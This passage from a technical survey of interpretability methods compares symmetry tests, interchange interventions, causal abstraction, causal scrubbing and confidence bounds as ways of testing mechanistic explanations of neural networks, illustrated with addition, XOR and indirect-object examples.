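| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Memorization can't explain these results. We would expect the reversal if the models use words such as "not" and "never", which remain in the first row but not in the second. The two styles also differ in other ways, such as sentence length, so the comparison is not perfect. With all the words present, the models scored 93% to 98% on the items without the clues, so they can draw the inferences, even if they use a shortcut when one is available.

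Too much invariance can have other causes. On yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when all the passages containing the evidence were removed. A simple classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models were probably using knowledge of biology. In other cases, a model defaults to one answer. When nouns were removed from the input, one model gave the same label to at least 96% of the items on three benchmarks.

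Perfect consistency can be a mistake when the task is to imitate people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares language models with the survey respondents they are meant to simulate. People gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a question about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time.

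## Comparison with interchange interventions, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Renaming or reordering items in a prompt can show that a model depends on something it should ignore, but the model's answers alone don't reveal which part of it is responsible. Interchange interventions can identify that part because they change one internal part at a time. Causal abstraction, the theory behind them, defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

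### Two routes to the same state

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention changes some of the rules, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value. Two translations connect the models: τ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

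τ(network's state under I) = algorithm's state under ω(I)

for every intervention I that ω covers.

A researcher can get from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm in two ways. They can run the network with the intervention and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. Mathematicians draw these two routes as a square and say that the diagram commutes if both give the same state.

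Equivariance and causal abstraction both require a diagram to commute. For equivariance, transforming the input and then running the network must give the same result as running the network and then transforming its output. This compares the network with itself on two inputs, whereas causal abstraction compares the network with an algorithm under changes to internal parts.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task about four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm computes Y₁ (whether the first pair matches) and Y₂ (whether the second does), then checks whether they agree. For the input (square, square, triangle, pentagon), Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is "false". Exchanging the pairs gives (triangle, pentagon, square, square), and the answer is still "false". Suppose an experimenter runs the network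 on the original input but patches in Y₁ from the exchanged one. Both variables are then false, so the algorithm outputs "true", although the correct answer for both inputs is "false". A network that stores Y₁ in the patched component should also output "true", but we couldn't predict this just from knowing that the network gives correct answers.

Researchers can't try every intervention, so they usually score an explanation on a set D of input pairs. In each pair, x is the base, the input on which the network runs, and s is the source, the input that supplies the new value. Suppose that the activations v are meant to hold the algorithm's variable Y. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which network and algorithm give the same output after the exchange:

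IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(x; v ← v(s)) = A(x; Y ← Y(s))].

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, and 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. If s equals x in every pair, the exchange changes nothing, so IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

### Taking the source from the orbit

If the source comes from the base's orbit, so that s = gx, a task symmetry supplies a set of pairs with known predictions:

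- If g leaves Y unchanged, patching must leave the output at f(x).
- If the answer depends on the input only through Y, patching must change the output to g′f(x).
- If Y carries only part of the relevant information, the algorithm may imply an answer that is wrong for both inputs, as with the shapes.

The first two predictions require only the network's output on x and the rule g′, so an experimenter can test a claim about one component without specifying the rest of the algorithm.

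In the extreme case, the experimenter takes a layer through which all information about the input passes and replaces all its activations with those from the run on gx. The patched run then outputs f(gx), and comparing this with g′f(x) is the ordinary symmetry test on outputs. That test needs no labels. It also uses no map from the algorithm to the network's parts, so it can't show which part represents a given variable.

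### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher hypothesizes that a certain unit holds a + b and a later layer adds c. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so a network that adds correctly passes every permutation test on its outputs. It would pass even if the unit held b + c and a later layer added a.

Patching separates these possibilities. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source, a unit that holds a + b brings 9 into the run, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. A unit that holds b + c brings in 14, and the output is 1 + 14 = 15. The table adds three more possibilities and two sources from the base's orbit:

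| Source | Unit holds a + b | Unit holds b + c | Unit holds a + c | Unit holds the total | Network ignores the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 6 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The source (4, 5, 9) can't distinguish b + c from a + c, because its first two numbers both exceed the base's by 3, but the two reordered sources can. Reordering never changes the total, so no reordered source can distinguish a unit that holds the total from one that doesn't affect the output. To detect a variable that the symmetry leaves unchanged, an experimenter needs sources from outside the orbit.

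Measuring the unit while swapping the first two numbers would also distinguish a + b, which the swap doesn't change, from b + c, but it wouldn't show whether the network uses the unit.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran a version of this experiment on GPT-2 small, which they trained until it perfectly added three numbers from 1 to 10. In each layer, they searched for 256 directions that they could swap between inputs as if those directions held a particular number or partial sum. The search method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of the activations to maximize interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

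Up to layer 4 of 12, the three numbers were represented separately. At layer 11, only the total could be located. In the layers between, every partial sum had an intermediate IIA, and the sum of the first two numbers had the highest. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this to the order in which GPT-2 processes the numbers, since at the second number it has access to the first but not yet to the third. The model's answers therefore have the task's symmetry, although the steps that produce them do not.

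The total had perfect IIA at every layer, but this is little evidence about the order of addition, because swapping in everything the answer depends on must produce the source's answer, whatever steps the model used to compute it.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore allow an explanation to use one algorithm for some inputs, another for others, and no internal structure for inputs that fit neither. An explanation can then gain accuracy by covering fewer inputs, so they report how many inputs it covers at each level of accuracy.

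### What patching misses when the order is fixed

Patching can also miss a fault that reordering the input exposes. Suppose a network has to report the largest of three numbers, and every prompt in the experiment lists them in ascending order. The network has learned to copy the last number, but the researcher hypothesizes that a unit holds the largest.

Patching the unit from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3) gives 9, as the hypothesis implies. Every other exchange between ascending lists also matches the hypothesis, so IIA is 100%. Yet the network answers 4 for (9, 5, 4). Testing more ascending lists would not reveal the error, because their last number is always their largest. The test needs reordered lists as sources, since patching from (9, 5, 4) gives 4 instead of 9.

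An intervention can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism, as the coset interventions did in networks that couldn't use cosets.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and checks for a predicted change in the output. Causal scrubbing, a method from the research organization Redwood Research, exchanges activations that should be interchangeable and checks that performance stays the same. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes two kinds of replacement:

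- If the hypothesis assigns a variable to a component, the component may receive its activation from any input on which that variable has the same value.
- If the hypothesis treats a component as unimportant, the component may receive its activation from any input at all.

The experimenter makes these replacements throughout the network and compares its average loss with the original loss.

Causal scrubbing therefore tests an invariance. The hypothesis divides the inputs into classes for each component, and exchanging that component's activations within a class should not change the model's behavior. For example, if a unit holds a + b, its activation on (1, 2, 3) can be replaced with its activation on (0, 3, 8), since a + b is 3 in both cases. A class can contain part of one orbit along with inputs from others. This one includes only two of the six orderings of (1, 2, 3), namely (1, 2, 3)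 and (2, 1, 3), but it also includes many lists with a different total.

One test in the post compared 24 hypotheses about the order in which a program, built for the test, added four digits. All 24 imply the same sums, so no test on the outputs could separate them. Scrubbing gave the correct order a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits to be added made no difference, as it should. The other orders had higher losses, which increased with the number of additions they got wrong.

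If a hypothesis treats several steps as one block, causal scrubbing can't show how that block computes its result, just as output tests can't show whether the whole model uses a lookup table or a shared rule. For example, the hypothesis "this part sorts the list" is compatible with any sorting method.

### When gains and losses cancel

More seriously, scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that is wrong about the outputs themselves. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives two examples.

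One concerns XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The model simply returns the first bit, and the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing then replaces each input with a random one that has the same second bit, which makes the model's output a coin toss:

| Input | XOR | Model's output | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
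| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after, so the false hypothesis passes. This model does no better than chance, but the same problem can occur in models that perform better.

In the other example, the correct answer is the sum of a list whose last number is always 1 or −1. The model returns the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. To test the hypothesis that the model ignores the last number, scrubbing replaces that number at random. In half of the cases, nothing changes. In a quarter, a 1 becomes −1, which offsets the extra 2 and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter, a −1 becomes 1, and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels.

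Comparing the model's outputs pair by pair catches both errors if the tester chooses a suitable symmetry. In the second example, reversing the sign of the last number changes the correct sum by 2. The hypothesis implies that the model's output stays the same, but it changes by 2, so the hypothesis fails on every pair. Reordering the other numbers would not expose the error, because their order affects neither the model's output nor the output the hypothesis implies.

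For XOR, swapping the two bits leaves the correct answer unchanged. The model violates this symmetry on 01 and 10, and the hypothesis implies violations on the same two inputs, so their violation rates are equal. However, the model outputs 0 and 1 on these inputs, respectively, while the hypothesis implies 1 and 0. Flipping only the first bit is a better test because it always reverses both the correct answer and the model's answer, while the hypothesis implies that the model's answer never changes.

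Scrubbing would catch both errors without the orbit if the experimenter compared each scrubbed output with the model's original output instead of averaging the error against the labels. The post similarly recommends examining the loss on individual samples. A reader commented on the post that scrubbing is best understood as a way to compute a prediction from a hypothesis, and that false hypotheses can yield true predictions.

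### How many explanations fit one network

Even an explanation with a perfect IIA may have perfect rivals. IIA depends on the alignment map, which converts activations into coordinates that separate the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

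- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

As with a freely fitted r(g), the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can do the algorithm's work itself.

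The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues often learned one, even for networks that can't do the task. On a version of the shape task that used lists of numbers, flexible maps reached an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights. For indirect object identification, the algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the prompt's name order was A, B, A or A, B, B. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only with the trained model.

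This is strong evidence that a high IIA means little when the map is very flexible. The contrast between trained and untrained models suggests that linear maps are more informative, but some networks may store variables in a form that linear maps can't capture. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows how many rival explanations there can be. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR perfectly. The network is small enough that the experimenters could run every circuit separately, and they found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates.

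These interpretations had to do more than produce correct outputs. The diagram had to commute at every step, meaning that translating a neuron's inputs and applying the proposed gate had to give the same result as running the neuron and translating its activation. Such conditions are a natural starting point for an axiomatic approach, in which researchers first state what every valid explanation must satisfy and then check each step. Abstract interpretation is a comparable, long-established method in program analysis, and Geiger and colleagues identify it as a special case of causal abstraction.

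Yet the circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The experimenters also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 minimal placements with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from spare capacity.

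Pretrained models also have this problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that still handle indirect objects when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt but shared only 96 connections. The circuits from 20 such searches used 7,382 different connections in total, and only 11 were in every circuit.

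Chen and colleagues conclude that all these mechanisms are active when the model runs normally. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that many circuits suffice, because setting the other connections to zero puts the model in an unusual state. Ablation can itself improve a circuit's performance, as it did when the prompts repeated the indirect object.

### Whether equivariance narrows the choice

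*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions invariances as one kind of additional evidence that could make an explanation more trustworthy. For perfect alignments, however, the requirement adds nothing. Let T be the map that reads Y from the activations, so that T(v(x)) = Y(x) for every input, and suppose that the algorithm implies Y(gx) = r(g)Y(x). Then

T(v(gx)) = Y(gx) = r(g)Y(x) = r(g)T(v(x)).

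Any map, however contrived, that gives the correct value of Y on every input therefore also transforms correctly under the symmetry. The unrestricted maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem pass the symmetry test. All 85 XOR circuits also pass a swap test on their outputs, because each circuit is correct on all four inputs.

Equivariance doesn't select a single algorithm either. A network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Swapping the inputs leaves the first formula's intermediate results ("a or b" and "a and b") unchanged and exchanges the second's ("a without b" and "b without a"). Both formulas respect the symmetry, so if both align perfectly with the same network, swapping the inputs can't distinguish them.

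The requirement is a stricter test when the tester also limits the map, for example to linear functions, or fits it on some members of each orbit and tests it on the others. A map that has only memorized its training examples should then fail.

Requiring one circuit to handle a whole orbit can also rule out candidates. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. When they banned these three connections, they still found good circuits for each name order separately, but no circuit required to handle both orders reached 80%. The requirement narrowed the choice considerably, but the 20 circuits still had almost nothing in common.

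The same paper applies an invariance test to edge attribution patching, a method for finding circuits that estimates each connection's importance from gradients. Changing only the names in the prompts changed which connections the method selected, and the selections overlapped less as the experimenters kept more connections. Changing the names doesn't alter the task, so a circuit that depends on particular names is a poor candidate for a general explanation. The instability could come from the gradient estimates, from the model using different connections for different names, or from both.

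A correct model's answers must respect the task's symmetry, but the model can compute them by asymmetric steps, so it would be a mistake to prefer explanations whose internal steps are symmetric. Requiring every internal variable to treat the three numbers alike would have excluded the sum of the first two, which was the best of the partial sums in GPT-2.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to the ambiguity by asking the easier question of whether two models share an algorithm, whatever it may be. They make variants of each model by changing parts that supposedly don't matter to the task. If the models share an algorithm, a variant's activations should be no closer to its original's than to the other model's. They turn this comparison into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the models are indistinguishable by this measure.

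They checked the score on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Reordering the list never changes the answer. They built six transformers by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Models with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting models. On a task involving indirect objects, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

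This is promising because all six hand-built algorithms would pass any reordering test. But for the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to decide which parts don't matter. If many different circuits suffice, both that choice and the resulting variants are partly arbitrary.

### How sure to be of a score

Any of these scores can mislead if the sample is small or if the experimenter stops testing at a favorable moment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score between 0 and 1 as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. With a sample size fixed in advance, a standard bound guarantees an estimate within ε of the true average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

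n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This requires 738 runs for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. The guarantee no longer holds if the experimenter keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at every sample size. One version adapts to how much the scores vary and needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in the experiments. For example, it certified in 102 runs that a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small recovers at least 90% of the model's preference for the indirect object, while the simpler version took 1,875.

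The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of runs. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee removed half of the neurons in one layer and compared the smaller network with the original under exchanges of activations. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being exchanged, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement under different interventions. Likewise, a confidence interval around 100% on ascending lists would not apply to lists in another order.

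A violation rate is also an average of zeros and ones, so these methods apply to symmetry tests. But inputs from the same orbit are related, so a tester should draw the base inputs independently and count each orbit's average as one observation. If 300 independent pairs show no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is still about 1%.

Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score from identifying the right explanation, and the method addresses only the estimate. Two incompatible explanations could both receive a certificate.

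### Defining interpretability through symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, give symmetry a much larger role. They argue that existing definitions of interpretability are too informal to test or to guide the design of models, and propose that a model is interpretable to a particular person if it satisfies four conditions:

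- Inference equivariance: the person can predict the model's outputs.
- Information invariance: the model keeps only the input information that matters for the task.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's concepts have the same meaning as the person's.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class that the person can reason about, such as linear models.

The first condition is another commuting diagram. Translating an input into the person's terms and applying the person's mental model must give the same result as running the model on the input and translating its output. "Symmetry" here means any change that preserves structure, including a translation between a model and a person, so it need not be a transformation of the input with a known effect on the answer.

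Barbiero and colleagues identify three difficulties with inference equivariance and introduce the other three conditions to address them in turn. First, checking it on every input is infeasible, since there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels. Second, some translations don't preserve meaning. Third, a person who can predict every output may still not understand how the model produces it.

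Mechanistic explanations still face the third difficulty. Someone who can add three numbers can predict the adding network's output perfectly, whether its unit holds a + b or b + c. Structural invariance restricts the kind of model, but it doesn't distinguish these two versions either, because both consist of two additions.

Barbiero and colleagues also consider the objection that no universal definition is possible, and reply that three of the conditions refer explicitly to a human user. They say that researchers can add further symmetries if the existing ones miss important properties, and that simple examples can convey the ideas to researchers whom the mathematics may put off. They leave the formal derivation of existing criteria from the four conditions to future work. Until someone completes it, the proposal supports stating interpretability claims as testable equations more strongly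 than it supports these four conditions in particular.

The table compares the methods as ways to test a mechanistic explanation:

| Method | Needs | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry test on outputs | A transformation with a known effect on the answer | Unwanted dependence on names, order or position | Where a variable is; differences between algorithms with the same outputs |
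| Symmetry test on activations | Access to activations and a rule r(g) fixed in advance | A component that changes in the wrong way | Whether the network uses the component |
| Interchange interventions | An algorithm, a map to the network's parts and varied input pairs | Where a variable is and how it affects the output | Shortcuts that match the variable on every input tested |
| Causal scrubbing | A hypothesis about which inputs each part treats alike, and usually labels | Distinctions that the network uses but the hypothesis leaves out | Gains and losses that cancel; the steps inside a block |
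| Causal abstraction | Translations of states and interventions, with limits on the map | Any mismatch under the interventions covered | Rival explanations that fit equally well |
| Confidence sequences | A bounded score and a stated sampling rule | Claims that the sample is too small to support | Whether the score measures the right thing |
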